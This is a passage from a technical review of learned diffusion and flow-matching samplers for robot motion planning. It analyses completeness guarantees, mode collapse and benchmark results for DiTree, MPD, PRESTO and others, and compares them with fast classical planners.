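Every noise draw therefore gives the same result, the average of the experts' controls in that context. *Velocity Scaling in Flow Matching* (Saied and Fleuret, 2026) uses the same velocity to explain why image models lose detail when they take few steps. With two steps, the first takes the noise halfway to the average image of the class. Imperfect training may make a real network's one-step output vary a little with the noise, but there is no reason to expect this variation to cover the control space.

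Suppose experts steer a car around an obstacle at 0.5 rad/s and go left as often as right. Their average turn rate is zero, so the one-step network drives straight at the obstacle. *MARS Policy* (2026) warns that deterministic policies can collide for this reason. DiTree's collision check rejects such an edge, which wastes the sample.

If training scales the two turns to −1 and 1, two Euler steps with the ideal velocity map the noise u₀ to a turn rate of 0.5·tanh(u₀) rad/s. The table shows how the results change with the number of steps.

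| Euler steps | Within 0.05 rad/s of an expert's turn | Gentler than 0.25 rad/s | Sharper than 0.5 rad/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 14% | 42% | 0% |
| 4 | 89% | 4% | 0% |

With four steps, the sampler produces both of the experts' turns but never a sharper one. *Particle Dynamics of Flow Matching and Classifier-Free Guidance* (Cai, Su and Wang, 2026) shows that this is true in general. The ideal velocity is (m − u)/(1 − t), where m is the average of the expert sequences that could have led to the current point u. With n steps, the last step starts at t = 1 − 1/n and has length 1/n, so it lands exactly on m. Because m is an average of expert sequences, it always lies in their convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains them all.

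Cai and colleagues prove that the output lies in this hull for any number of steps if the data are bounded, as controls always are. The exact flow also approaches the hull. This is consistent with the earlier result that an exact solver gives full support, because that result requires a bounded Lipschitz constant, and Cai and colleagues' bound for the ideal velocity grows without limit as t approaches 1.

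Better training and more steps bring the sampler closer to the experts but don't give it full support. This is a problem when the solution requires something the experts never did. DiTree's local map doesn't show what lies beyond its edge, so two problems can give the network the same input but need different controls. If one of them needs a turn of 0.8 rad/s that the experts never made, a model that matches the experts perfectly never samples it.

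### Why one step still works in DiTree

Hassidof and colleagues nevertheless found that one step gave the best overall results. A plausible explanation is that the tree gets its variety from starting edges at many different vertices and from aiming 15% of them at a random state instead of the goal, which changes the context. But when DiTree selects the same vertex again and aims at the goal again, an ideal one-step network proposes exactly the same edge, so an edge that collided the first time will collide every time.

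In their tests, aiming at a random state every time did about as well overall as aiming at the goal 85% of the time, and it helped in complex scenarios. That fits the explanation, but random targets would also help a network with varied outputs, because they spread the search.

The experiments also differ from the proof by giving every edge a fixed length of 64 controls instead of a random duration. With full support over control sequences, this would probably matter little, because a sequence of 64 controls could follow the solution as its controls change, and the proof could place its balls 64 controls apart. The planner would also have to detect when an edge passes through the goal before its end, especially if the rest of the edge hits a wall.

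With both the fixed length and the single step, though, DiTree resembles the incomplete RRT variant that Kunz and Stilman studied, which also combines random targets with a fixed duration and a single choice of control for each target. This means the theorem doesn't cover the planner in the main experiments unless the network's errors happen to provide full support, though the resemblance doesn't prove that DiTree would miss a path.

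A model can generate a sample in one step without returning the average of the possible outputs. *Uncertainty in a Single Pass* (2026) describes MeanFlow, which learns the average velocity over a time interval. Adding the average velocity over the whole route to the starting noise gives the route's end point directly. In the car example, an ideal MeanFlow model would turn left for positive noise and right for negative noise.

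*Ada3Drift* (2026) also notes that one-step training can preserve different options, whereas a single Euler step along an ordinary flow can have a large error. But *From Flow to One Step* (2026) says that recent methods that reduce the number of solver steps do not explicitly preserve varied trajectories. Hassidof and colleagues avoided more elaborate one-step methods because they complicate training. Even a perfect MeanFlow model would only reproduce the experts' choices, so it would still never sample some regions.

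### Models with many steps can collapse too

*Immiscible Diffusion Policy* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ordinary diffusion models keep both options when the training data contain them equally. A robot had to push a T-shaped block that started 180 degrees from its target orientation, so it could turn the block clockwise or anticlockwise. The researchers put each demonstration in the same training batch as its mirror image, so neither direction had an advantage.

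Ten models trained from different random seeds each had a preferred direction for turning the block, and took it in 97.6% of attempts on average. Eight of them never turned it the other way in 50 attempts. The preferred direction differed between models, so the task itself didn't favour either direction.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues ruled out the solver as the cause of the imbalance by running it with a denoiser built directly from the expert data, without training a network. This denoiser used both directions about equally. From 256 noise draws, its outputs matched 174 different expert sequences, while the trained models' outputs matched only 2.6 on average. They attribute the imbalance to the random pairing of noise and actions in training, which can give very similar noisy inputs opposite actions as targets. The network learns a response close to the average, and small chance differences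 in training then bias it towards one side.

These results don't show that the other direction has zero probability. If its probability were 5%, 50 attempts would still miss it about 8% of the time. A planner that draws hundreds of samples would soon find a direction with a 5% probability, but not one with a probability of one in a billion, and 50 attempts are not enough to distinguish the two cases.

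Zhang, Chen and colleagues try to keep both directions by matching noise to actions within each batch to minimize the total distance between the pairs. Similar actions then tend to come from similar noise. In three simulated tasks with two options, the share of the rarer option rose by a factor of 6.0 to 14.6. In two tasks with four options, the method recovered options that the ordinary models never produced.

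In a flow model, the same kind of matching would make the noise depend on the expert's action, so step 3 of the one-step derivation would no longer hold. A single step could then give different results for different noise draws. But those results would still be averages of expert actions, so matching can't provide full support either.

### One lower bound for every context

The completeness proof requires a single positive number p such that every iteration succeeds with probability at least p, and a network can have full support in every context without providing one. Uniform controls provide such a number because their distribution never changes, but a network's distribution depends on the context, which varies with the vertex and target the planner has just chosen.

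Suppose the first attempt to reach the next ball succeeds with probability 1/4, the second with 1/9, the third with 1/16, and so on. Every attempt has a positive chance of succeeding, but the probability that they all fail is 3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16 × … = 1/2, so half of all searches would never reach the ball.

Hassidof and colleagues' proof allows the probability of landing in a given ball of controls to get arbitrarily close to zero as the context varies. A modest extra assumption rules this out, namely that the robot's state and target stay within closed, bounded regions and that the network's output changes continuously with both. Because an occupancy grid has only finitely many patterns, the probability then has a smallest value over all contexts, and full support makes that value positive. Most ordinary networks are continuous in this sense, so the assumption is reasonable, but the theorem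 should state it.

### How small a positive probability can be

The theorem doesn't determine how large p is, and p can be extremely small even when the network has full support. If the network's turn rate is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1 rad/s, and the only way through needs a turn rate between 0.8 and 0.9 rad/s, then the required turn rate is at least eight standard deviations from the mean. The table compares the network with three repairs, the last of which mixes in turn rates drawn uniformly from the car's full range of −1 to 1 rad/s.

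| Sampler | Chance of a suitable turn rate | Average number of tries |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 1.6 × 10¹⁵ |
| Network plus noise with standard deviation 0.1 | 8 × 10⁻⁹ | 130 million |
| Network plus noise with standard deviation 0.5 | 2% | 51 |
| 90% network, 10% uniform | 0.5% | 200 |

At 1,000 tries per second, the network alone would take about 50,000 years on average. The theorem still applies because the network has full support, but the wait is impractical. Adding a little noise reduces the average to about a day and a half. Adding a lot of noise does better than the uniform mixture here, but it changes every proposal, including the good ones, while the mixture leaves nine in ten unchanged.

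The probability is much lower for a sequence of controls. Suppose each of 64 controls must fall in a range that a uniform draw hits 5% of the time. If the planner draws them independently, the probability that all 64 land in range is 0.05⁶⁴, or about 5 × 10⁻⁸⁴. An RRT draws one control and holds it, so its probability is still 5%. The proof's bound is pessimistic because errors in individual controls can partly cancel, but independent noise on every control is still a weak fix for long edges. It is much more effective to sometimes draw a single random control and hold it for a random duration.

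### Alternating with a plain planner

*Refined Analysis of Asymptotically-Optimal Kinodynamic Planning in the State-Cost Space* (Kleinbort, Granados and colleagues, 2019) describes a way to combine planners that also works here. The method alternates between AO-RRT and any other planner that grows the same tree. AO-RRT is a kinodynamic planner that works like an RRT but treats the cost of reaching a state as an extra coordinate. As with mixture sampling, alternating at worst halves AO-RRT's chance of reaching the next ball in an iteration, and the other planner need not be complete.

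DiTree could fill the other planner's role if every second iteration were fully random, as in a plain RRT, and the rest used the network. The completeness proof would rely only on the random iterations, so it would hold regardless of how many solver steps the network takes, whether it has collapsed or how its output depends on the context. In DiTree, the network accounts for about 94% of the running time. If a random iteration takes about as long as the rest of a network iteration, adding one after each network edge would lengthen the search by about 6%.

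The same scheme can preserve asymptotic optimality. Hassidof and colleagues propose to obtain this by building DiTree on AO-RRT, but their argument again relies on the network having full support. Full support is unnecessary if every second iteration is a plain AO-RRT iteration. However, the 2019 proof reuses the faulty step from Kleinbort and colleagues' 2018 proof, so it needs the same repair, with balls that grow along the trajectory.

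Random iterations restore the guarantee of completeness, but they may not help the planner find paths any sooner. In Hassidof and colleagues' tests on a simulated four-legged robot with eight joint torques to control, the plain RRT never found a path within the 120 s limit. Even with random iterations added, any path found on such a robot within that limit would almost certainly depend on the network.

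## How much does a learned sampler help, and where does it fail?

A learned sampler helps most when the robot has complicated dynamics. DiTree's network raised a simulated car's success rate from about 45% to 73% on maps it hadn't been trained on. The case is weaker for robot arms, because researchers have often compared learned samplers with slow versions of the classical planners, and the fastest versions can now plan an arm's motion in less than a millisecond. Learned samplers tend to fail on problems unlike their training data, and on problems whose solution passes through a region the network rarely samples.

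### Early results against uniform sampling

Ichter and colleagues tested their sampler on a simulated spacecraft that crosses an asteroid field to pick up a piece of debris between its two arms. The 12-dimensional state consists of position, velocity and three joint angles for each arm. When the network supplied half of the samples, the planner came within a few percent of the lowest possible path cost almost at once. With uniform samples alone, the path cost was still over 60% above the optimum after 10,000 samples.

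The arms probably explain part of this gap. The planning objective penalizes moving them heavily, and their position hardly affects whether the spacecraft hits an asteroid, so good paths keep them nearly still. The network learned this pattern and drew one joint angle from only a few fixed values. Two uniform samples almost never have similar arm positions, so a path through them keeps moving the arms.

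The learned sampler helped less in a simple geometric problem with ten cube-shaped obstacles. It found a path about as often as uniform sampling did, and mainly shortened the path. That advantage shrank when both samplers were used with BIT*, a planner that concentrates on samples that could still improve its current path.

Ichter and colleagues also varied the learned share λ in the spacecraft problem and settled on 50%. The cost converged equally fast for every share from 25% upwards. But at 75% or more, the planner kept failing on a few problems even as the number of samples grew, because the network missed an important region and there were too few uniform samples to cover it. Above 50%, the running time also rose quickly, because the learned samples crowded into small regions and each had more neighbours to connect to.

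In a problem with three narrow passages, the learned samples sometimes cut corners, producing paths through obstacles. The collision checker rejected these paths, and the uniform samples supplied alternatives. To test the sampler on unfamiliar problems, Ichter and colleagues trained separate networks on mazes of low, medium and high complexity, then tried each network on all three kinds. The network trained on simple mazes did worst in complex ones, though still much better than uniform sampling. Simple mazes have few obstacles, so it had learned to sample the middle of the space, with velocities towards the goal.

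### DiTree on unseen maps

Hassidof and colleagues trained DiTree's network on a single maze, once for a car (six state variables and two controls) and once for a four-legged "ant" robot (29 state variables and eight joint torques). They then tested both robots in 15 scenarios on other maps, with 20 trials per scenario and a 120 s limit per trial.

Besides RRT and SST, they tested the network alone as a baseline. It simulates whole trajectories from the start, one after another, until one reaches the goal without a collision or time runs out. The table gives the car's success rates and the mean planning time of the successful trials.

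| Car scenario | RRT | SST | Network alone | DiTree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 scenarios | 45.0%, 67.3 s | 47.3%, 66.2 s | 46.0%, 20.7 s | 73.3%, 23.3 s |
| Large 1 | 65%, 91.2 s | 50%, 95.6 s | 100%, 2.1 s | 100%, 19.9 s |
| Warehouse 1 | 50%, 90.2 s | 55%, 95.1 s | 0% | 95%, 21.7 s |
| XL 2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 65%, 43.0 s |
| Huge 1 | 35%, 88.2 s | 50%, 70.5 s | 0% | 5%, 115.2 s |
| Corridor | 100%, 66.8 s | 100%, 57.1 s | 100%, 24.2 s | 10%, 44.2 s |

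With the ant, DiTree succeeded in 35.7% of trials and the network alone in 7.3%. RRT and SST each failed in all 300 trials.

DiTree's search tree is worth the extra time only on the harder maps. On three of the car's maps, including Large 1, both DiTree and the network alone always succeeded, and the network alone was seven to nine times faster. On XL 2, the network alone never reached the goal, but DiTree usually did, because it could keep the good part of a trajectory and try a different continuation from there.

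Hassidof and colleagues describe DiTree as four times faster than the classical planners, but the mean times in their table give a ratio of just under three. Neither ratio reliably measures the speedup, because each mean leaves out the failed trials. RRT never solved four of the maps, so its mean covers only the easier ones, while DiTree's mean includes trials of 40 to 50 s on those four. On the three maps where both planners succeeded in at least 95% of trials, DiTree was 2.1, 4.4 and 6.1 times faster than RRT.

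### The Corridor map

In the Corridor scenario, DiTree succeeded in only two of 20 trials with the car, while every other planner succeeded in all 20. Hassidof and colleagues found that most vertices in DiTree's search tree were dead ends. A car that is heading for a wall too fast to stop or turn has not hit anything yet, so its state passes the collision check. But every continuation from that state ends in a crash, so DiTree wastes an edge each time it selects such a vertex.

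The network solved this map every time on its own because it started each attempt from the beginning instead of from a dead end. The failure therefore comes from how DiTree chooses vertices, and Hassidof and colleagues suggest pruning the tree or selecting vertices more carefully.

Adding one random RRT iteration after each network edge would restore DiTree's completeness guarantee but help little here. A plain RRT needs 67 s on this map, and the random iterations would get only about 5% of the running time, so they would take roughly 20 minutes to do the same work. Running a separate RRT on the CPU while DiTree's network uses the GPU would be better. If the two planners failed independently and didn't slow each other down, together they would have solved about 83% of the car trials, compared with 73% for DiTree alone.

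### A rerun with the ant robot

Talmi (2026), in *Optimizing H-Graph Hybridization for Diffusion-Guided RRT*, reran the published ant network in 15 mazes. With the default settings, 11 of 44 attempts (25%) succeeded. This is lower than the 35.7% Hassidof and colleagues reported, but with so few attempts the difference could easily be due to chance.

Talmi then ran DiTree 15 times in each maze, using five random seeds and three settings for how often the network aims at the goal. At least two runs succeeded in 11 of the 15 mazes, and fewer than two succeeded in the other four. If every run had a 25% chance of success in every maze, only about one maze in 12 would have fewer than two successes. The failures are therefore concentrated in certain mazes, where running DiTree again is unlikely to help much.

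Where at least two runs succeeded, Talmi merged their paths.

1. Put all the states and edges of the successful paths into one graph.
2. Wherever two paths pass close to each other, try to connect them with a short motion.
3. Keep the connections that a local planner finds feasible.
4. Search the graph for the shortest path.

The merged path was on average 9.7% shorter than the best single path, and it was longer in only one maze. In the five mazes where the default settings also succeeded, it was 18.2% shorter than the default path. Merging takes 15 runs instead of one, so it is better suited to a robot that will repeat the same route many times than to one that needs a path right away.

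The method works by cutting out detours. In one maze, two paths of length 47.3 and 50.3 followed the same corridor, and each made unnecessary loops near its end. The merged path omitted the loops and was 33.7 long.

Merging is harder for a robot with dynamics, because two paths can pass through nearly the same place with different leg positions and speeds. As with rewiring in S3F-RRT*, a connection that ends slightly off the second path shifts every later motion. Talmi describes a check on each connection but does not describe re-simulating the motions after it, so an engineer should simulate the whole merged path before using it.

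That example came from a second experiment, in which the network edited a rough plan instead of starting from pure noise. The rough plan steers straight at the target, with some random variation. The default setting succeeded in 8 of 19 attempts, even though each run had 500 s. Merging shortened the best path by an average of 6.8% in 12 mazes, but four had only one successful path, which left nothing to merge. In the other eight, the average reduction was 10.2%.

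### Were the baselines slow?

In a typical scenario, Hassidof and colleagues counted about 10,500 collision checks per minute for DiTree and 798,600 for the classical planners RRT and SST. DiTree spends 94% of its time running its neural network.

The classical planners' count works out to 75 microseconds per check, including the planner's other work. That is slow for a car with six state variables on a flat grid map. RRT and SST came from the Open Motion Planning Library (OMPL), a fast C++ library, but Hassidof and colleagues connected it through Python to their own collision checker and the simulator's step function, so slow calls took up much of the running time.

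DiTree and RRT used the same collision checker and simulator, but speeding up these routines would help RRT much more. RRT spends most of its time on them, so it could become many times faster. DiTree would speed up by only 6% even if they took no time, because its network takes 94% of the runtime. A faster network would instead favor DiTree, and could speed it up by a factor of almost 18. Hassidof and colleagues expect large gains from compressing the network and processing samples in batches.

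The car results therefore show that DiTree needs far fewer simulated edges, but not that it would run faster than a well-written RRT. The ant results are harder to attribute to slow code, because the ant's simulator, MuJoCo, is already compiled. Talmi points out that the ant moves forward only if its legs work together, and that unbalanced controls can make it tip over or stall even when the way is clear. Random torques rarely produce a coordinated step, so a faster RRT would mostly run more simulations in which the ant falls.

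### Planners that take microseconds

For robot arms, much faster classical planners already exist. In *Motions in Microseconds via Vectorized Sampling-Based Planning*, Thomason, Kingston and Kavraki (2023) sped up sampling-based planners by a factor of more than 500 without special hardware. This brought planning times down to microseconds for robots with 7 to 14 degrees of freedom.

The speed comes from instructions that ordinary processors already have. *VAMP-MR* (2026), which extends the method to several arms, explains that one such instruction can apply the same operation to eight numbers at once. The planner uses this to test eight configurations in parallel, spread along the edge rather than next to each other.

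Suppose an edge has 64 test configurations, and an obstacle blocks eight in a row. A planner that tests them one by one from the start needs 29 tests on average to find the collision. The vectorised planner first tests every eighth configuration in one batch, which always includes a blocked one. If the edge is free, the vectorised planner needs eight batches instead of 64 separate tests.

Some of the speed comes from a simpler robot model. According to *Multi-Robot Motions in Milliseconds* (2026), the planner represents the robot as a set of spheres and compiles collision code for that robot. It still tests separate configurations along each edge, so it can miss a thin obstacle between them, as a slower planner can.

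Running the planner on a graphics processor is another way to speed it up. *pRRTC* (2025) does this for all of RRT-Connect, including the growth of the trees. On tasks where an arm must reach into a confined space, it was up to six times faster on average than the best earlier planners, and its solution times varied less. Moving only the collision checks to a graphics processor works less well, because the planner then has to keep sending data back and forth.

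This leaves little time for a network to save. *Think Fast and Far* (2026) puts vectorised planning at tens of thousands of plans per second, or less than 0.1 ms per plan. Ichter and colleagues' network needs a few milliseconds to generate its samples, enough time for a vectorised planner to solve dozens of problems.

Planning time may also stop mattering to the whole system. *ReVAMP* (2026) reports on a manipulation system rebuilt around a vectorised planner. The new version made ten times as many planning queries, yet its total planning time fell by a factor of nearly 20. Constrained planning then took 1% of the running time, so even an instantaneous planner would cut the running time by only 1%, unless its paths also saved work in later steps.

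These planners handle geometric problems, in which an arm can follow any collision-free path. Their results don't show whether a learned sampler is worthwhile for a car or a walking robot, where the planner has to simulate every edge.

### Learned samplers for robot arms

The usual learned baseline for arms is MPNet, which gets its random samples from dropout. In *GAIDE*, Soleymanzadeh, Liang and Zheng (2026) compared it with two later learned samplers, SIMPNet and their own GAIDE, and with several classical planners. They tested a six-joint arm on six kinds of task, such as reaching into bins and shelves. The classical planners had as much time as GAIDE took on average. The table shows averages over the six tasks.

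| Planner | Samples | Success | Planning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bi-RRT (RRT-Connect) | Uniform | 80% | 2.6 s |
| BIT* | Limited to those that could shorten the path | 73% | 3.6 s |
| GAIDE | Learned | 58% | 3.6 s |
| SIMPNet | Learned | 54% | 4.2 s |
| MPNet | Learned | 49% | 2.8 s |

Bi-RRT had the highest success rate in every task and was always faster than GAIDE. Soleymanzadeh and colleagues conclude that GAIDE outperforms the benchmark planners across all the tasks, but their data support this only for path length, where GAIDE averaged 4.81 and Bi-RRT 16.2. However, GAIDE's planner removes unnecessary waypoints before returning a path, and they don't mention doing the same for Bi-RRT.

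The result may be due more to the planner around the network than to the samples. All three learned samplers use MPNet's planner, which extends only the newest configuration at each end and then tries to repair the path if it collides. Bi-RRT keeps every vertex of both trees and can grow from any of them, so one bad sample does little harm. The comparison did not include Bi-RRT with a mix of learned and uniform samples.

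The choice of classical baseline can decide such a comparison. A few months earlier, Soleymanzadeh, Liang and Zheng (2025), in *PerFACT*, used the same six kinds of task to test a network that generates a whole path without a search. Their only classical planner was AIT*, which also tries to optimise the path. Given about 1 s, it solved 42.1% of the problems, far fewer than Bi-RRT later solved with somewhat more time. Their network solved 52.4% in about 0.2 s, and MPNet solved 51% but took almost 19 times as long as their network. They give SIMPNet's average as 51.8%, just below their own network's, but the six SIMPNet results in their table average 60.4%, which would put SIMPNet first.

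The training data came from cuRobo, a classical planner that runs on a graphics processor, but the evaluation did not include cuRobo. Generating 3.5 million training paths took about six days, or 0.15 s per path, which is less time than the network takes to plan one. A single cuRobo query may take longer than this average if the software solved many problems at once. A network trained to imitate a fast planner should still be compared with that planner.

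In *PerFACT*'s test on an unfamiliar scene, the network reached the goal in every problem but avoided collisions in only 28%. MPNet and SIMPNet, which check for collisions while they plan, succeeded in 36% and 38%. Neural MP, an older network without a search, succeeded in 1%.

Drawing several paths and checking them afterwards can compensate for some of a network's errors. In the tests in *Flow Motion Policy*, the network's success rate was competitive with cuRobo's on most tasks, and it took less time to plan. With the best of N sampled paths, it was also comparable to the classical sampling planners and much faster. Drawing more paths helps only if they differ enough. If each of eight paths has an independent 50% chance of being collision-free, at least one will be collision-free 99.6% of the time, but if all eight are identical, the chance stays at 50%.

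### A network against a search in whole rooms

The largest of these comparisons involves a robot arm on a wheeled base. In *MoMa-NMP*, Kan, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a network on about 6.7 million demonstrations to steer the base and arm together through cluttered rooms. The network plans a few steps at a time from depth camera and laser scanner data. They tested it on 9,937 simulated problems from the same generator as the training data.

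| Planner | Time limit per plan | Success | Hit an obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | None (acts continuously) | 87.0% | 12.3% |
| RRT-Connect | 60 s | 85.3% | 0.0% |
| cuRobo | 3 s | 46.9% | 0.0% |

The network and RRT-Connect have almost equal success rates, but nearly all of the network's failures were collisions, while none of RRT-Connect's were. The network doesn't check its movements against a map before making them, so the soundness argument doesn't apply to it.

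RRT-Connect was also given the exact shape of every obstacle and eight suitable end positions for each problem, which a real robot would lack. On a subset of 1,000 problems, it solved 9.2% within 3 s, 50.5% within 12 s and 81.0% within 60 s, whereas cuRobo hardly improved after 3 s. Kan and colleagues used the OMPL version of RRT-Connect. If a vectorised version achieved even a tenth of the 500-fold speed-up on this robot, 60 s of search would take 1.2 s.

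Faster planning would not make up for an incomplete map. When Kan and colleagues replaced the exact obstacle shapes with a rough map built from a single simulated sensor view, RRT-Connect's success rate fell from 54.1% to 8.6% and cuRobo's from 36.2% to 6.5%. In 80 trials in real rooms, the network succeeded 62 times, cuRobo 23 times and RRT-Connect 17 times. The two classical planners planned only once, from the first view, while the network kept updating its plan as more of the room came into view. All 18 of the network's failures were collisions, some with obstacles that the sensors could barely detect and others with objects, such as chairs, that were not in its training scenes.

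## What changes when the network's trajectory is handed to an optimiser?

An optimiser can often turn a network's rough trajectory into a smooth, collision-free one, but it lacks the guarantees of a tree planner. It may fail to find a path when one exists, and it usually tests for collisions only at chosen points along the trajectory. Checking the finished trajectory separately restores soundness, and falling back on a sampling-based planner can restore completeness.

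### How an optimiser gets stuck

A trajectory optimiser starts with a complete path from start to goal, called a seed, and adjusts all of it at once. If the path is a list of waypoints q₁, q₂, …, equally spaced in time, a typical cost is

Σ ‖qₖ₊₁ − qₖ‖² + λ·Σ max(0, ε − d(qₖ)),

where d is the distance from the robot to the nearest obstacle (negative if they overlap), ε is a safety margin and λ is a weight. The first sum favours short, even steps, and the second penalises waypoints that are too close to an obstacle. CHOMP, a well-known optimiser, follows the gradient of such a cost downhill until no small change lowers it any further. This local minimum may still contain a collision.

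Suppose the wall across the disc robot's room has two gaps, one 3 m to each side of the straight line to the goal. The seed is that line, 8 m long with 22 waypoints. The thickened wall is 0.8 m deep, so two of the waypoints lie inside it, each about 0.2 m from a face. The collision term pushes each one towards its nearest face, one back towards the start and the other on towards the goal. Neither moves sideways, because the gaps are much further away than the faces. If λ is large, both waypoints end up outside the wall and the collision term falls to zero, but the step between them still goes through the wall.

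That step is longer than the others, so the robot would have to move faster there. *Motion Planning Diffusion* (Carvalho, Le and colleagues, 2023) gives speeding up through obstacles as an example of a local minimum.

A seed that goes through one of the gaps but clips its edge by 5 cm is much easier to repair. For a waypoint in the middle of the wall, the nearest free space is now the gap, so the collision term pushes it sideways. If the seed misses the gap by half a metre, every waypoint in the wall is again closer to a face than to the gap, and the optimiser gets stuck as before. The seed therefore only has to pass roughly through one of the gaps.

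Generative models suit this job because they can produce seeds through both gaps instead of averaging the two routes into the straight line. *Warm-Starting Optimization-Based Motion Planning for Robotic Manipulators via Point Cloud-Conditioned Flow Matching* (2025) notes that earlier seeding networks were often deterministic and gave the optimiser only one seed. In *DiffusionSeeder* (2024), a diffusion model supplied varied seeds to cuRobo, which made planning 12 times faster on average and 36 times faster on harder problems.

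### Steering the samples during denoising

A longer paper also called *Motion Planning Diffusion* (Carvalho, Le and colleagues, 2024) combines the network and the optimiser in one loop. Its method, MPD, represents a trajectory as a B-spline, a smooth curve shaped by a few control points. The network learns from earlier solutions in one environment and takes only the start and goal as input at planning time, so new obstacles affect the result only through the cost.

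1. Start from noise and denoise the control points in 15 steps.
2. In each of the last three steps, also take four gradient steps down the cost, without moving far from the network's output.
3. Do this for a batch of trajectories in parallel, and keep those that are free of collisions and within the joint limits.

The main test used a simulated seven-joint arm in a warehouse scene with a table, two shelves and added objects that were not in the training data. For each of 100 problems, 100 trajectories were generated. Only 18.4% of the network's own trajectories were valid, compared with 73.5% of MPD's. MPD found at least one valid trajectory for 96.0% of the problems, compared with 67.8% for an optimiser that started from straight lines. Each trajectory lasted 10 s, long enough that speed and acceleration limits mattered little, so the test mainly measures collision avoidance and reaching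 the goal.

Steering during denoising also worked better than optimising afterwards. Carvalho and colleagues trained a network on about 100 human demonstrations with a real arm, then put boxes in the way. The network alone produced no valid trajectories. Optimising its finished samples made 37% of them valid, while steering the samples during denoising made 78% valid. They explain that a trajectory is harder to move out of an obstacle once a large part of it lies inside.

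MPD took 0.56 s to generate 100 trajectories. The network took only 0.057 s of this and cost gradients took almost all of the rest, so a faster network would save little time. RRT-Connect took longer to find a single path than MPD took to generate the whole batch, but it ran through Python and used a general-purpose physics simulator to check collisions. Like DiTree's baselines, it was probably far slower than it needed to be.

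### Repairing finished seeds

*PRESTO* (Seo, Cho and colleagues, 2024) keeps the network and the optimiser separate. To represent the scene, it checks a fixed set of arm configurations, taken from earlier solutions, for collisions and gives the results to the network. The network, a diffusion model, generates a batch of seed trajectories, and the optimiser, TrajOpt, improves them for a fixed number of iterations. PRESTO then returns the trajectory with the fewest colliding waypoints.

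Seo and colleagues trained the network on 50,000 trajectories from cuRobo and tested it in simulation on an arm reaching into a three-tier shelf, with 180 problems at each of four difficulty levels. The table shows success rates with about 1 s of computing time. The TrajOpt figures come from the reported gaps between TrajOpt and PRESTO.

| Planner | Level 1 (empty shelf) | Level 4 (3–4 objects per slot) |
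|---|---|---|
| PRESTO | 97.8% | 90.6% |
| TrajOpt without learned seeds | 71.1% | 53.3% |
| Bi-RRT | 70.6% | 46.7% |

At Level 4, only 51.1% of the trajectories from PRESTO's network were collision-free before optimisation, so the optimiser had to repair nearly half of them. A version of the network that received point clouds instead of the collision list did almost as well, at 47.2%, but its trajectories went 12.3 cm deep into obstacles on average, compared with 3.7 cm for PRESTO's. Seo and colleagues found that the shallower collisions took fewer iterations to repair.

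The two kinds of planner also fail differently. PRESTO failed on 17 of the 180 problems at Level 4, and each time it returned a colliding trajectory, because it always returns the best one it has. Bi-RRT failed on 96, where it ran out of time and returned nothing.

### Penalties and hard constraints

MPD and PRESTO both use penalties, so an optimiser may accept a collision if removing it would raise the rest of the cost by more than it lowers the penalty. Suppose the smoothest path puts a waypoint 10 cm inside an obstacle, and the penalty grows with the square of the depth. If the penalty weighs nine times as much as smoothness, the lowest-cost path still has the waypoint 1 cm inside. If it weighs 99 times as much, the waypoint is 1 mm inside. A penalty proportional to the depth, like the one in the cost above, can push the waypoint out completely if λ is large enough. A safety margin also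 helps if it is larger than the remaining depth.

A solver must satisfy a hard constraint to within a small numerical tolerance or report failure, and can't trade it against smoothness. *Warm-Starting Collision-Free Model Predictive Control With Object-Centric Diffusion* (2026) describes executing the diffusion model's trajectories directly as unsafe, and uses them as initial guesses for a solver with hard constraints. The constraints cover collisions and the arm's equation of motion, so the solver also has to find joint torques that produce the motion, which a network that proposes only states doesn't provide.

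*Integrating Flow Matching and Model Predictive Control for Safe Robot Navigation* (Holzmann, Pfefferkorn and colleagues, 2026) uses hard constraints while the robot is moving. Its flow matching model learned from about 1,800 paths that a person drove with a simulated wheeled robot. The model generates a batch of paths, the system picks one that avoids the known obstacles, and a model predictive controller follows it. Every 50 ms, the controller uses the latest sensor data to optimise the robot's motion over the next few seconds, then applies the start of the solution.

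The controller must bring the robot back to the path by the end of its planning period, which may be impossible if a new obstacle forces a long detour. Holzmann and colleagues therefore run up to 15 controllers in parallel, planning between 1.0 and 3.8 s ahead, and use the shortest plan that satisfies the constraints. Each controller enforces the constraints at 20 points along its plan. At the robot's top speed of 1.5 m/s, these points are about 8 cm apart in the shortest plan and almost 30 cm apart in the longest, so the checks are coarsest when the robot needs the biggest detour. If the obstacle is round, with a radius of 0.5 m including the robot's own, a straight step between two permitted points can cut about 2 cm into it. A margin of a few centimetres would prevent that, but it would not prevent a long step from crossing a thin wall.

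With all 15 controllers, the robot succeeded in all ten runs for 11 of the 12 combinations of obstacle layout and replanning rule, and in nine of ten for the other. Ten successes in ten runs are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 26% (at 95% confidence). Holzmann and colleagues suggest that if no controller finds a solution, the robot should plan further ahead, as far as computing time allows. That doesn't guarantee the robot a safe way to stop, and they say they prioritise adaptability and empirical performance over conservative formal constraints.

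### Generating many trajectories and keeping those that pass

*Flow Motion Policy* generates 100 paths, tests their waypoints against a safety distance and returns the first path that passes, without using an optimiser. Averaged over six kinds of simulated task, the success rate rose from 50% with one path to 73% with 100, and the planning time rose from 0.16 s to 0.58 s. On a real arm, successes rose from 10 to 26 out of 30.

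All 100 paths failed on about a quarter of the problems, which would almost never happen if the paths failed independently. The table shows the same comparison for MPD, including a rerun in *BridgeFlow* on flat maps full of obstacles. The last column assumes each path has the same independent chance of being valid.

| Test | Paths per problem | Valid paths | Problems with a valid path | Expected if independent |
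|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPD, warehouse with new objects | 100 | 74% | 96% | over 99.9% |
| MPD, maps from training | 40 | 42% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| MPD, unseen maps | 40 | 19% | 83% | over 99.9% |
| MPD, training problems shifted and rotated | 40 | 6% | 52% | 90% |
| *Flow Motion Policy*, six tasks | 100 | 50% | 73% | over 99.9% |

The failures are therefore concentrated in certain problems, where drawing more paths is unlikely to help much, perhaps partly because the paths are too similar. For one problem, *Flow Motion Policy* produced 45 collision-free paths out of 100, but the gripper positions at matching waypoints were only 4 cm apart on average. These paths were probably variations on a single route, so an obstacle across it would block them all. In another test, MPD did badly when the same problems were rotated, because its network had learned absolute positions. *BridgeFlow* first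 moves every problem into a standard position and orientation, and 75% of its paths were still valid in that test.

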